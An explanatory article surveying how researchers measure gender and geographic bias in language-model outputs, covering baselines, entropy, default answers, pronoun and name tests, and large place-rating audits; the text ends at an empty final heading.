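# Gender and geographic bias in text written by language models, and how it is measured

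## What counts as bias in generated text

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece from a list of probabilities. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People who ask them for stories, biographies, reading lists or travel advice usually leave some details open, and the model fills them in. Researchers speak of gender or geographic bias when, over many answers, some genders, cities or countries appear more often than they should. Deciding how often each should appear is difficult, and different studies have used standards that contradict one another.

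The request "Write a short biography of an engineer" gives no gender, name or place. But a biography needs a name, usually mentions a place, and is awkward to write in English without pronouns. If an answer begins "Elena Novak grew up in Boston, where she took apart her father's radios", the model has chosen a name, a city and a pronoun that the request didn't specify. This one answer doesn't show whether the model favors a gender or place, since the next attempt might produce a man from Lagos.

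### From probabilities to a pronoun

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one may take several. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Uganda", which splits into "U", "g" and "anda". A name's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so names that take several tokens tend to get lower probabilities.

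At each step, the model gives every token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a biography has to open with "She" or "He", and the model gives "She" a probability of 0.4. Over many runs, about four in ten biographies will open with "She". A setting called temperature (T) changes the probabilities by making each one proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's score. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, which can increase a mild skew, while raising it makes the probabilities more equal.

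A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and bias is a property of the whole distribution of those answers. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study of its own models, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) warn against drawing conclusions from one or two responses.

One example illustrates the effect of post-training, which shapes how a model answers people after it has learned to predict text. Post-training usually combines example answers with rewards for the answers that people prefer. Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini only the prompt "44:4" under two user names. Before the reward stage, the answer to "Melissa" was about adults and infants, and the answer to "Anthony" was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both users that 44 divided by 4 equals 11.

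### Who appears, how, and for whom

Studies of bias in generated text ask three different questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

One is who appears: how many of the engineers are women, and how many live in Boston. Answering it takes little more than counting.

Bias can also appear in how the text describes people. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, asked three models for biographies and character sketches of people in 63 occupations without mentioning gender, then looked for words that distinguished the women from the men. In GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of engineers, the words associated with women included "empowered" and "young", and those associated with men included "startup" and "technical". Equalising the numbers of men and women would not remove that difference. Recent models often write more women than men into such biographies,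 so a head count alone could suggest that gender bias had gone away.

Bias can also affect the person using the model. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness towards users first-person fairness, to distinguish it from fairness towards the people whom a system ranks or assesses. If Mary and John send the same request for career advice and, over many tries, Mary hears more about nursing and John more about medicine, the model treats its users unequally. To test for this, the researchers held the prompt fixed and changed only the user's name.

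Even-handed answers may not be enough to show that a model is unbiased. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked in several models for the internal signal that tracks how expert the user seems. The user's gender, race and social class shifted that signal even when tests of the output found no gap. When the researchers altered the signal directly, the models' behaviour changed too, so the signal has some effect on what a model does, but a shift in it is not in itself an unfair answer.

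### Representational harm

The main concern about generated text such as biographies and stories is representational harm, which occurs when a system leaves a group out or portrays it in a demeaning or stereotyped way. This is distinct from the better-known problem of allocational harm, in which an algorithm distributes opportunities such as loans or job interviews unfairly. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, argue that representational harm matters in its own right, even if nobody later loses a job as a result, because language helps keep social hierarchies in place.

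"Language (Technology) Is Power" reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many never explained what was harmful, to whom, or why. About one in six gave only a vague motivation or none. Calling a pattern a bias is a value judgement, and a paper that reports only the pattern leaves that judgement to its readers.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, divide the behaviours that cause representational harm into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. They distinguish the behaviour, which is in the text, from the harm it does in the world, which is to reinforce a hierarchy between social groups. On their account, this harm starts as soon as the text appears, and changes in readers' beliefs may follow. Counting pronouns measures the behaviour, but its effect has to be argued for separately.

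Erasure is the hardest of these to pin down because the evidence for it is something missing. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that establishing it requires describing a better alternative. Sometimes one output is enough to show erasure. If a news summary reports that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", a better version would say that police officers shot and killed him. The engineer example has no such obvious correction. There is nothing wrong with one biography of a man from Boston, so the better alternative has to be a better mixture of biographies, which is the baseline.

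### Four candidates for a baseline

A baseline is the distribution with which a researcher compares a model's outputs. Without one a skew is only a skew.

The simplest standard is that each group should get an equal share of mentions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, scores a model as unbiased in representation if it mentions the groups at equal rates. This standard needs no outside data and does not carry past exclusion into new text. Equal shares are often an unstated assumption in a formula. For example, *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) describes a score that takes the logarithm of the probability of a female word divided by that of a male word, averaged over a list of jobs. The score is zero when the two words are equally likely. However, equal shares depend on which groups are listed (with three genders, each is due a third),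 and they make little sense for places, since few people would want as many stories set in Liechtenstein as in India.

Bias can be judged against labour and population statistics, which come from outside the model and which anyone can check. If a model's biographies matched these statistics, someone who read many of them would get a roughly accurate picture of who does each job. But the figures belong to a particular country and year. Most studies of jobs use figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which sort workers into men and women only and which Mickel and colleagues concede may not fit the rest of the world. The figures also reflect past discrimination, so a model that matched them would repeat its results. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compare a model's biographies with the US figures but state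 that the figures are a reference point, not a target.

Measuring geographic bias also requires choosing which population to count. Schwöbel and colleagues used the number of English speakers in each of 127 countries, because their models had learned from English text. GPT-2, a model from 2019, did badly by that standard. It gave "I live in Canada" nine times the likelihood of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why the probabilities should match population at all, rather than, say, the distribution of the model's users across countries. That seems a fair question, and it can't be answered by comparing probabilities with population figures.

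A third possible standard is the model's training text. *Gendered by Design*, an explainer from GENDER.ED at the University of Edinburgh, gives the usual explanation that written sources more often describe doctors as men and nurses as women, and models learn the pattern. Comparing output with training text shows whether a model copied, enlarged or reversed a skew. This helps trace causes, but training text is a poor standard of fairness because a model that copies skewed text accurately still produces skewed text. Companies also tend to keep their training data private.

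Which gender a dataset appears to favor depends on which words are counted. *ROBBIE* (2023) found the word "female" in more documents than "male" in most of the collections it examined, but pronouns showed the opposite pattern. It suggests that writers use "female" to mark a departure from an assumed male norm. Gadhia and colleagues found a similar split in a collection of example answers for post-training, where female words were 7.7% more frequent than male ones overall, but most of the 15 occupations they studied appeared mainly with men.

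The last candidate is what human writers do with the same task. Fiction doesn't have to match population statistics, and this baseline at least compares stories with stories. For *Experimental Narratives*, Beguš (2023) gave 250 American crowdworkers and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, identical prompts about a human who creates an artificial human. In the people's stories, 56% of the characters were male and 41% female. The models' stories had 57 male and 76 female characters, not counting those without a gender, so the models lean female relative to these writers.

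Comparing a model with different human writers might change whether it counts as biased. Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, compared how often six models and the people in two collections of human answers used masculine nouns for people in general in French. The models used such nouns in a larger share of their answers than the people in one collection did, and in about the same share as the people in the other. A model could also match human writing and still stereotype, because human writing has biases of its own. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) compared human and GPT-3.5 stories written from the same prompts, and in both sets the female protagonists were linked more strongly to appearance and less strongly to intellect than the male ones.

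Some studies compare generated text with benchmarks that are not meant as ideals. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compares the same stories with US labour figures and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. A close match with the ratings is a sign of stereotyping.

### The same hundred biographies, judged twice

Whether generated text under-represents a group depends on the baseline used for comparison. In a hypothetical example, a model writes 100 biographies of engineers, 40 about women and 60 about men, and women make up 20% of the engineering workforce. The model under-represents women by ten biographies if the baseline is an equal split, but over-represents them by a factor of two if the baseline is their share of the workforce.

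*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* measures the gap with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed shares and the baseline shares. The distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1 against equal shares and ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2 against the workforce. It has no sign, so a study that reports only the distance doesn't show the direction of the skew. A model that wrote no female engineers would also score 0.2 against this workforce.

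Measuring bias also requires choosing a threshold. Schwöbel and colleagues say that a model erases a country when its share in the baseline is more than three times its share in the output. By that rule, neither men nor women count as erased in the 100 biographies, whichever baseline is used. The researchers note that a US fair-hiring guideline would imply a much stricter factor of 1.25. By that factor, men are underrepresented relative to the workforce (80 divided by 60 is 1.33), and women are exactly at the threshold relative to equal shares (50 divided by 40 is 1.25).

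Chance can also produce an uneven split. If a model made each engineer male or female with equal probability, about 3% of batches of 100 engineers would still include 40 or fewer women.

### Entropy

Some studies measure how much the answers vary, which requires no baseline. The usual measure is entropy, in bits. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the different answers, where p is each answer's share of the total.

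When the only possible answers are "she" and "he", an even split gives the maximum entropy, 1 bit. A 90 to 10 split gives about 0.47 bits, and a model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero. The invented example, with 40 women and 60 men, has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum.

Entropy doesn't show which gender appears more often, because 90 women and 10 men score the same as 10 women and 90 men. The score also depends on where entropy is measured. Gadhia and colleagues compute it at every token of a biography and average the results, which measures how spread out the model's next-word probabilities are. A model could score high on that average by varying its wording between biographies and still describe every engineer as a man.

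## Single examples and repeated questions

Many claims about what a language model favors start with one person noticing an odd answer. An online post, *Does your GPT-5.5 also love Valparaíso in Chile !?*, invited readers to ask OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a random city and see whether it also named Valparaíso. Posts like this are useful because few researchers would think to test for that city.

Measuring how often a model gives such an answer requires asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. For *GPT-5.5 Behavioral Fingerprint*, the software vendor Tosea asked GPT-5.5 for a random city 30 times and got Valencia nine times, Lisbon eight and Kyoto six. The answers had an entropy of 2.51 bits, which is possible only if no other city came up more than twice, so Valparaíso came up at most twice. The post was right that the model keeps returning to a few cities, but Valparaíso doesn't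 seem to be the favorite, unless a difference in wording or settings made it less common in Tosea's test.

One of the best-known early examples of gender bias in a language model comes from word2vec, a 2013 model that learned from Google News articles and represents each word as a list of 300 numbers. *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation* (Liu, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) recounts that subtracting the numbers for "woman" from those for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting those for "homemaker" from those for "computer programmer". In a famous example of the opposite problem from early 2024, Google's Gemini drew Black, Asian and female soldiers of Nazi Germany, probably because Google had overcorrected for a lack of variety. Neither example shows how often a model produces such results.

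### Japan, Canada and Brazil

In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-5.1 the request "Name a country, please." in 200 separate queries at a temperature of 0.3. The answer was Japan 168 times (84%).

If the 200 answers are independent, the standard error of that share is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 200), or about 2.6 percentage points. Doubling it gives the usual 95% margin of about 5 points either way, so the true rate is probably between 79% and 89%. This margin covers only random variation in one model's answers to one sentence at one temperature. More repetitions would shrink it but would not show how the model responds to other wordings.

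When the researchers changed the prompt to "Please name a country.", Canada came first with 104 answers. The other 96 must have been Japan, because a third country appeared only when they raised the temperature to 1.0. Japan's share had therefore fallen from 84% to 48%, a 36-point drop that chance can't plausibly explain.

The choice of model mattered as much. With the first wording and a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4.1 answered Brazil in 190 of 200 cases, while GPT-5 mostly answered Japan and answered Brazil four times. These models all come from one company, but a user who tested only one could correctly report that it usually answers Japan, or that it usually answers Brazil, depending on the model.

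However, the low temperature exaggerates the effect of the wording. Suppose that Japan and Canada were the only candidates and that each name was a single token. Because each probability is proportional to exp(z/T), the ratio of 168 to 32 at a temperature of 0.3 would be only about 1.6 to 1 at a temperature of 1. Japan would then get about 62% of the answers with the first wording and 49% with the second. Moving the word "please" would still change the favorite, but Japan's share would fall by 13 points rather than 36.

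### Measuring the strength of a default

A default is the answer a model gives most often when many would do. Janowicz and colleagues propose measuring its strength by how far the temperature has to rise before another answer appears with some regularity:

strength ∝ min{T > 0 : p(i) > δ for some answer i other than the default}

Here p(i) is the share of answers that go to i, and δ is a threshold the researcher chooses. With δ at 5%, Japan is a weak default for GPT-5.1, since Canada already had 16% of the answers at a temperature of 0.3. Brazil is a stronger default for GPT-4.1. At a temperature of 0.7, all other countries together had only ten of the 200 answers, so none exceeded 5%.

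The researchers suggest this for future studies, but it works only where the temperature setting has an effect. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put short questions to 105 models through a commercial service and found that the answers of 47 models varied as much at a requested temperature of 0 as at 1. These included every Claude model tested and every GPT model tested from GPT-5 onwards.

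### The San Diego Zoo and 296 other defaults

Defaults that share a bias across many questions could distort what people read about the world more than a single default country would. Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?*, looked for such a pattern with category production, a method from cognitive psychology in which participants name examples of a category. They asked 11 language models for examples of 297 types of place, from zoos to wetlands.

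All 11 models consistently gave the San Diego Zoo as their zoo, ten gave the Everglades as their wetland, and eight mostly gave Paris as their city. Each answer is good on its own, but the list as a whole leaned towards the United States and the West.

The researchers measured the variety of the answers by the effective number of places, which is the number of equally common places that would produce the same entropy. It equals 2 raised to the power of the entropy in bits. GPT-5.1's 168 answers of Japan and 32 of Canada have an entropy of 0.63 bits, or about 1.6 effective countries, while the nearly even split under the second wording gives 2.0. Across the 297 types of place, the effective number generally rose with temperature, but it was no higher in later GPT models than in GPT-3.5.

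An earlier study by the same group, *Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* (2025), also found that less advanced models could name a wider range of places than the best ones then available. It compared six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that changing how the prompt described the concept or the geographic scale could lead models to name more places.

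The examples a model defaults to are not always the most famous ones. In *Stochastic Streets* (2026), researchers asked models for random addresses in four European cities. The models kept choosing from a small set of streets, and some also repeated particular house numbers, but several of the best-known streets never appeared. A tester who looked only for famous places would have missed these defaults.

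### Marcus and Amara

A model that invents a person usually has to invent a name too. In the early 2026 essay *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Benji Smith asked five Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 4.5 and 4.6) for a random given name 37,500 times in total. The models answered "Marcus" to 4,367 of the 18,503 requests for a male name (23.6%). The most common answer to the 18,997 requests for a female name was "Amara" (14.3%).

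These percentages average over 360 combinations of model, gender and prompt, most of which added random words or characters to the request to see whether they would vary the answers. Individual combinations could be far more extreme. For example, Opus 4.5 with the plainest prompt gave "Marcus" 100 times out of 100. Even then, the probability of another name could be as high as about 3%, because an event that never happens in n independent tries can still have a probability of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

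All the answers together had an entropy of 7.1 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about 137 names, although 1,680 different names appeared at least once. About one of those bits comes from the experiment's design, because half the requests were for each gender and only 11 names appeared under both. Within one gender, the average is nearer 6.1 bits, or about 70 names. Sonnet 4.5 was the least varied of the five models, at 4.47 bits for both genders together, while the two 4.6 models reached about 6.3.

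Half of the requests used a longer prompt that allowed names from any culture and period and told the model to imagine that all of them were equally likely. Across the five models, the longer prompt added about one bit of entropy, but for Sonnet 4.5 it lowered entropy from 3.9 bits to 3.1. With the short prompt, the most common names from Sonnet 4.5 were Marcus, James and Michael for men and Emma, Sophia and Sarah for women. With the longer prompt, "Amara" rose to 48% and "Hiroshi" became the most common male name.

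The 48% figure understates the change. Smith lists it under the female names, but it must be a share of all answers, male and female, to be consistent with the essay's statement that Amara and Marcus together made up 37% of Sonnet 4.5's output. If so, Sonnet 4.5 answered "Amara" to nearly every request for a woman's name from anywhere in the world. In five of the combinations that used this prompt, it gave no other name.

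The experiment can't reveal a preference for men, since every prompt specified the gender. Marcus's larger share means only that the top male name was more dominant than the top female one. The results hint at a geographic bias. The short prompt mostly produced names common in the United States, and the longer one produced names such as Saoirse and Ekundayo, which Smith regards as a new bias towards conspicuous variety. The essay supports this with examples but doesn't count the names by origin.

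### The same questions for 105 models

Parikh's test found such defaults across companies and in newer models. Between July and October 2026, 105 models from more than twenty developers, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a tree." Each model answered each request eight times. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of all answers. For trees, 95% of answers were "oak".

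People also tend to give the same answers as one another, so Parikh compared 20 of the categories with an older psychological study of American undergraduates. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The comparison is loose, because the students listed as many examples as they could while each model gave a single word.

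Countries were an exception. The United States was the students' own country, and 66% of them named it. The models named it twice in 820 answers and otherwise named countries such as Japan, France and Canada. A model's geographic lean depends on the kind of place the question asks for. A researcher who asked only about countries might conclude that models avoid the United States, whereas the answers about zoos and wetlands suggest that they favor it.

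The question about inventors is more relevant to gender. The usual answer was "Edison", and "Tesla" made up 95% of the others, so at least 95% of the answers named one of two men. Parikh warns that asking for one word favors people who are famous under a single name. A model that answers "Edison" might still include women in a list of ten inventors.

Small changes in wording also affected these answers. When asked to name a gemstone, the models divided their answers mainly among diamond, sapphire, ruby and emerald, and diamond made up only 30%. In a smaller test with 44 of the models, asking for "a precious stone" raised diamond's share to 88%. Asking those 44 models for an unusual fruit produced 12 different fruits instead of four, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. Smith's request for worldwide names also produced some answers more often than others.

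Newer models don't consistently give more varied answers. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to the common answers, while some of the latest Claude models moved away from them. Parikh found no clear trend across all the companies when comparing only models in the same size class. Claude Opus 4.5, which had answered "Marcus" 100 times in a row, was the most conventional of the 105 models.

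### A skew that appears in two steps

Asking one question many times can miss a skew that appears only when a user combines tasks. Chatbots usually refuse questions that invite racial discrimination, so Janowicz and colleagues tested for bias indirectly. In each of eight separate runs, they asked GPT-4o for 50 realistic people representative of greater Los Angeles, and obtained 381 usable personas in total. Compared with 2020 population statistics, the personas included too many Black and White people and too few Hispanic people.

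The researchers then gave each list to a fresh GPT-4o session, said that the people would appear in a crime story, and asked which of them had a criminal record. White people made up 27% of the personas but less than 6% of those GPT-4o selected. This pattern also differed from the city's arrest figures.

Janowicz and colleagues explicitly don't present this as evidence of racial bias. Arrest figures are themselves biased, which makes them a doubtful baseline. The researchers also didn't control for age or isolate the effect of race, and the wording of the prompts may have contributed to the pattern. Matched prompts that changed only a persona's race would address some of these problems. The probe does show that two requests that seem harmless separately can produce a worrying pattern together, and the same could happen with a persona's gender or home town.

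### Selective reporting

One example is enough to prove that a model can produce a certain kind of answer. Anecdotes also lead researchers to problems that their standard tests don't cover. They are poor evidence of how often a model gives such answers, mainly because people share the answers that surprise them.

Suppose a model makes each engineer male or female with equal probability, and 1,000 people each ask it for five biographies of engineers. On average, about 31 people will get five men, and another 31 will get five women. If only the first group posts screenshots, readers will see dozens of independent reports that the model writes only male engineers. The second group could post equally convincing evidence that it writes only female engineers. A screenshot may also leave out earlier messages or account settings that influenced the answer.

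Researchers can also report results selectively, even when they count carefully. Publishing only Parikh's result for trees would make the models seem almost unanimous, while publishing only the result for gemstones would make them seem fairly varied. Janowicz and colleagues give detailed figures for one pair of wordings, which shows that rewording a question can change the country named most often, but not that most rewordings do. They call their probes exploratory and hope others will follow them up. The simplest safeguard against selective reporting is to choose the questions and the number of repetitions in advance and publish every answer. Parikh has released all the prompts and transcripts, so anyone can check whether the striking categories are typical.

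## Fixed-choice tests of jobs, names and places

In a fixed-choice test, researchers choose the questions and the permitted answers in advance. The model fills one gap in a set sentence or picks from given options, so a program can score millions of answers without interpreting them.

### The probabilities of "he" and "she"

In the simplest sentence test, a researcher gives the model a sentence such as "I met a plumber the other day." and records the probability of each pronoun as the next word, without having the model write anything. Suppose "He" has a probability of 0.30, "She" 0.02 and "They" 0.01. "He" is then 15 times as likely as "She". The remaining 0.67 belongs to words such as "The", which don't indicate the plumber's gender, so researchers often divide each pronoun's probability by the total for the pronouns. This gives "He" a share of 0.30/0.33, or 91%.

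The division is often necessary. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, compare only the pronouns because a word like "the" can be more likely than any of them. But the division hides how often the model would use a pronoun at all. If the three probabilities were a hundred times smaller, the share of "He" would still be 91%, although the model would almost never use any of the three pronouns.

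Many studies report the logarithm of the ratio, which for the plumber is ln 15, or about 2.7. If "She" were 15 times as likely as "He" for a nurse, the nurse's score would be −2.7, and the average for the two jobs would be zero. A model that stereotypes every job can therefore look unbiased on average, unless the study reports male-dominated and female-dominated jobs separately.

### From Winogender to later models

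Two early test sets, Winogender and WinoBias (both 2018), test programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) quotes a WinoBias sentence: "The developer argued with the designer because he did not like the design." A biased program makes more mistakes when the correct answer goes against the stereotype for the job. Winogender sentences pair a worker with a second participant, such as a customer, and the programs' choices followed the actual shares of men and women in each occupation. Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote new sentences because later models have probably seen both sets in training.

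OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 tested the model with openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities it gave to male and female words as continuations. Male words were more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations tested.

Later models seem to follow job stereotypes more than they favor men across all jobs. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested 22 models and found that almost all of them overused "she" for jobs stereotyped as female and "he" for jobs stereotyped as male. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash used "she" in over 45% of their completions for female-stereotyped jobs and "he" in less than 4%. This test differs too much from the one used on GPT-3 to measure the change from GPT-3 to later models.

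Stereotypes can influence a model even when the text already gives the pronoun. In the task that Trinley and colleagues studied, the model reads about a technician who uses "they", then a customer who uses "she", and has to fill in the technician's pronoun. People almost never get this wrong. Inside ten open models, the researchers found three competing influences: the pronoun given for the technician, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotype for the job. A combination of the three accounted for at least 91% of each model's predictions.

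Researchers can also run the sentence test in the other direction, from name to job. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) gave the open model Apertus-8B male and female names and asked it to complete a sentence about what each graduate wanted to become. Female names led to "nurse" and "teacher", while male names led to "professional", followed by words such as "soccer player". But "lawyer" leaned toward female names, by about 60 to 40.

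Models can favor one gender even when a sentence mentions no job. AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024) describes a test of 28 models on sentences whose words had almost no association with either gender in the training data. Most of the models preferred "he" in "We appreciate that he's here" and "she" in a sentence about planning adventurous vacations. So a ratio of 15 for the plumber might partly reflect the rest of the sentence.

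### OccuGender

To separate the effect of the job from that of the sentence, Chen, C R and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, which they revised in July 2025, combine every job with every one of 50 prompts. Their test set, OccuGender, averages the results:

P(gender | job) ≈ (1/50) Σ P(gender | job, prompt)

All the jobs appear in the same prompts, so a prompt that favors men can't make one job look more male than another. The number of prompts also matters, because in early trials phrases such as "gave me suggestions" made models more likely to choose "he" and could override the effect of the job.

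Half of the prompts are direct questions about the worker's gender. The rest lead the model to use a pronoun, for example through a request to talk about the last time it met a firefighter. The 40 jobs come from US labour figures for 2021. On average, women held 89.2% of the positions in the 20 female-dominated jobs, and men held 94.4% in the 20 male-dominated ones.

The researchers tested ten open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. With the pronoun prompts, the male share for male-dominated jobs ranged from 73% to 94%, and the female share for female-dominated jobs from 55% to 87%. When the prompts asked for the gender directly, these shares ranged from 74% to 100% and from 54% to 87%, respectively.

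These models are heavily biased compared with a baseline of equal shares, but in the pronoun results no model gave the dominant gender a larger share than it has in the actual workforce. The models underestimated women's share of female-dominated jobs. Llama 3 8B gave "he" and its equivalents 41% of the total for jobs in which about 11% of workers are men. The paper deliberately doesn't define how an unbiased model should behave.

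Post-training did not remove the stereotypes. With the pronoun prompts, it raised the female share for female-dominated jobs in all five pairs of models. The largest rise was in Llama 3 8B, from 55% to 86%. For male-dominated jobs, the male share fell in three pairs and rose in two.

### Four ways of asking

Döll and colleagues tested whether the results depend on how a model is asked. They put 45 occupations into 20 sentences and gave these to four models in three ways. The models had to fill a gap where the pronoun belonged, choose the more likely of two complete sentences, or continue a sentence that stopped just before the pronoun. In a fourth test, the models listed ten first names for a person doing the job.

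In all four tests, the female share of a model's answers rose with women's share of the US workforce in each job. The researchers summarised each result with a straight line, which gives the expected female share of answers for any job. For gap-filling by GPT-4o, the line is −0.101 + 0.962 × (women's share of the job), so the expected female share for a job held equally by women and men is −0.101 + 0.481 = 0.38. The table shows the same calculation for each model and method.

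| Model | Fill the gap | Compare two sentences | Continue the sentence | List names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20% | 77% | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 85% | 40% | 37% |
| PaLM 2 Text Bison | 40% | 76% | 43% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 29% | 70% | 35% | 46% |

GPT-4o leans clearly male when it fills the gap and strongly female when it compares complete sentences, even though the sentences are the same. In each column, the models differ by at most 20 percentage points. A study that used only one of these methods could have reported a male or a female bias for all four models, depending on which one it used.

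The slope of each line shows how closely a model follows the workforce, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The slopes were 0.74 to 0.99 when models filled the gap but only 0.33 to 0.49 when they compared sentences. Names also followed the workforce less closely, perhaps because a model can balance a list of ten names but not a single pronoun.

The percentages probably exaggerate how strongly the models favored particular answers, because the researchers set the temperature almost to zero. The researchers also told the models not to use "they".

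### Choosing between two names

Names can suggest a gender without a pronoun. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse gave models 30 sentences with a gap, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and two first names to choose from. The names were among the 500 most popular for American girls or boys in the 1980s or 2010s. The researchers ran small models on their own machines and collected 300,000 answers.

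The models preferred names that were less stereotypically male. When the second name was more stereotypically male than the first, the odds of choosing the first were 1.28 to 2.20 times as high, depending on the model. If order had no effect, the models would choose the less male name about 56% to 69% of the time.

But the order of the names had a larger effect than gender. The models chose the first name in about 71% to 96% of cases, or 2.5 to 22 times as often as the second. The researchers randomized the order, so this shouldn't favor either gender overall, but many answers still depended mainly on a name's position in the prompt.

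Every model in the results favored less male names. The abstract also reports preferences for older and whiter names, but one model slightly favored younger names and two slightly favored less white ones. The age result is hard to call a bias, since sentences about a 45th birthday or a 20-year school reunion fit someone born in the 1980s better than a child.

A preference for women's names isn't necessarily favorable to women, since the models chose them more often than average for the sentence about a recent fight with a spouse. The paper also contains reporting errors. Its abstract gives the number of models as six, but its tables list five and are inconsistent about which versions of Llama and Gemma the researchers used. All the listed models date from 2024 or earlier, although the study is recent.

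### Ratings for 2,000 places

In an influential early test of bias about places, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of 2,000 populated locations. The models rated each location from 0.0 to 9.9 on topics that ranged from rainfall to the intelligence of the residents.

The researchers first checked that the ratings reflected real geographical knowledge. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. On measurable topics such as temperature and population density, the correlation with the true figures reached 0.89.

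The researchers argue that an unbiased model should give constant or random ratings, or refuse, when asked to rate residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. Instead, ratings were higher where living conditions were better, with much of Africa and South Asia near the bottom and Europe and North America near the top. The correlation between the ratings and infant survival, used as a proxy for prosperity, reached 0.70.

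To compare models, the researchers multiplied three quantities:

bias score = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answered. A model with a correlation of 0.5, an average distance of 1 point and an answer rate of 80% would score 0.5 × 1 × 0.8² = 0.32. The average scores over the five topics were 0.54 for Gemini Pro, 0.32 for Mixtral 8x7B, 0.19 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.09 for Llama 2 70B.

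A model can score low on a bias test and still be consistently biased. GPT-4 Turbo's stated ratings for morality had a correlation of only 0.10 with infant survival. The correlation rose to 0.55 when the researchers used the probabilities behind the ratings, which show differences too small to change the stated answer.

### The silicon gaze

Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) ran the largest fixed-choice test of places, reported in *The silicon gaze*. Between March and May 2025, they sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o. A typical question was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" In a separate instruction, they told the model to answer with one name and added "You have to pick one."

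The audit made 311 comparisons, from political stability and food to who was smarter, stingier or smellier. It covered four scales: 197 countries and territories; the states of the US and Brazil; 170 cities in the US and UK; and 162 neighborhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. It gave the model every pair in both orders, so countries alone required 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions per comparison.

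A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model rejected it both times. A split result counted as a tie. A country could score anything from −196 to 196. About 16% of the country comparisons ended in ties or refusals, which were most common on questions about personal traits such as ugliness or stupidity and least common on questions about safety or corruption. The researchers suspect that post-training taught the model to avoid insulting people but not to avoid judging societies.

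High-income countries ranked highest for "smarter", while most African countries were in the lowest group and Chad came last. Within Brazil, São Paulo ranked far above Amazonas and Maranhão. The neighborhoods that ranked highest for beautiful people tended to be richer or whiter. Rich places did not always come first. Iran came first for poetry and Costa Rica for "vibes", and Brazil and Nigeria did well for music. San Francisco came first among US cities for both start-ups and drug use, according to Axios' *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco* (2026).

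Kerche and colleagues explain the results with five types of bias. Availability bias favors places with plenty of accessible text about them, especially in English. They use it to explain why France leads for art and bread while much of Africa ranks low. Pattern bias repeats common word combinations, such as a country's name with "smart". Averaging bias reduces many sources to one popular story, such as Iran's classical poets. Trope bias repeats clichés, and proxy bias substitutes something countable for a vague quality, such as venture capital for entrepreneurial spirit.

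The audit doesn't test these types, though they are plausible. Kerche and colleagues describe their discussion as interpretive and did not correlate the rankings with income, web coverage or any other measure. Their explanations can also fit opposite results. Scarce text is supposed to put Western Sahara at the bottom for musicians and help put Iran at the top for poetry. In a University of Oxford (2026) announcement, Graham said that AI amplifies the biases in its data. The audit can't show amplification because it didn't compare the rankings with the training text or with people's opinions.

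### What a forced choice hides

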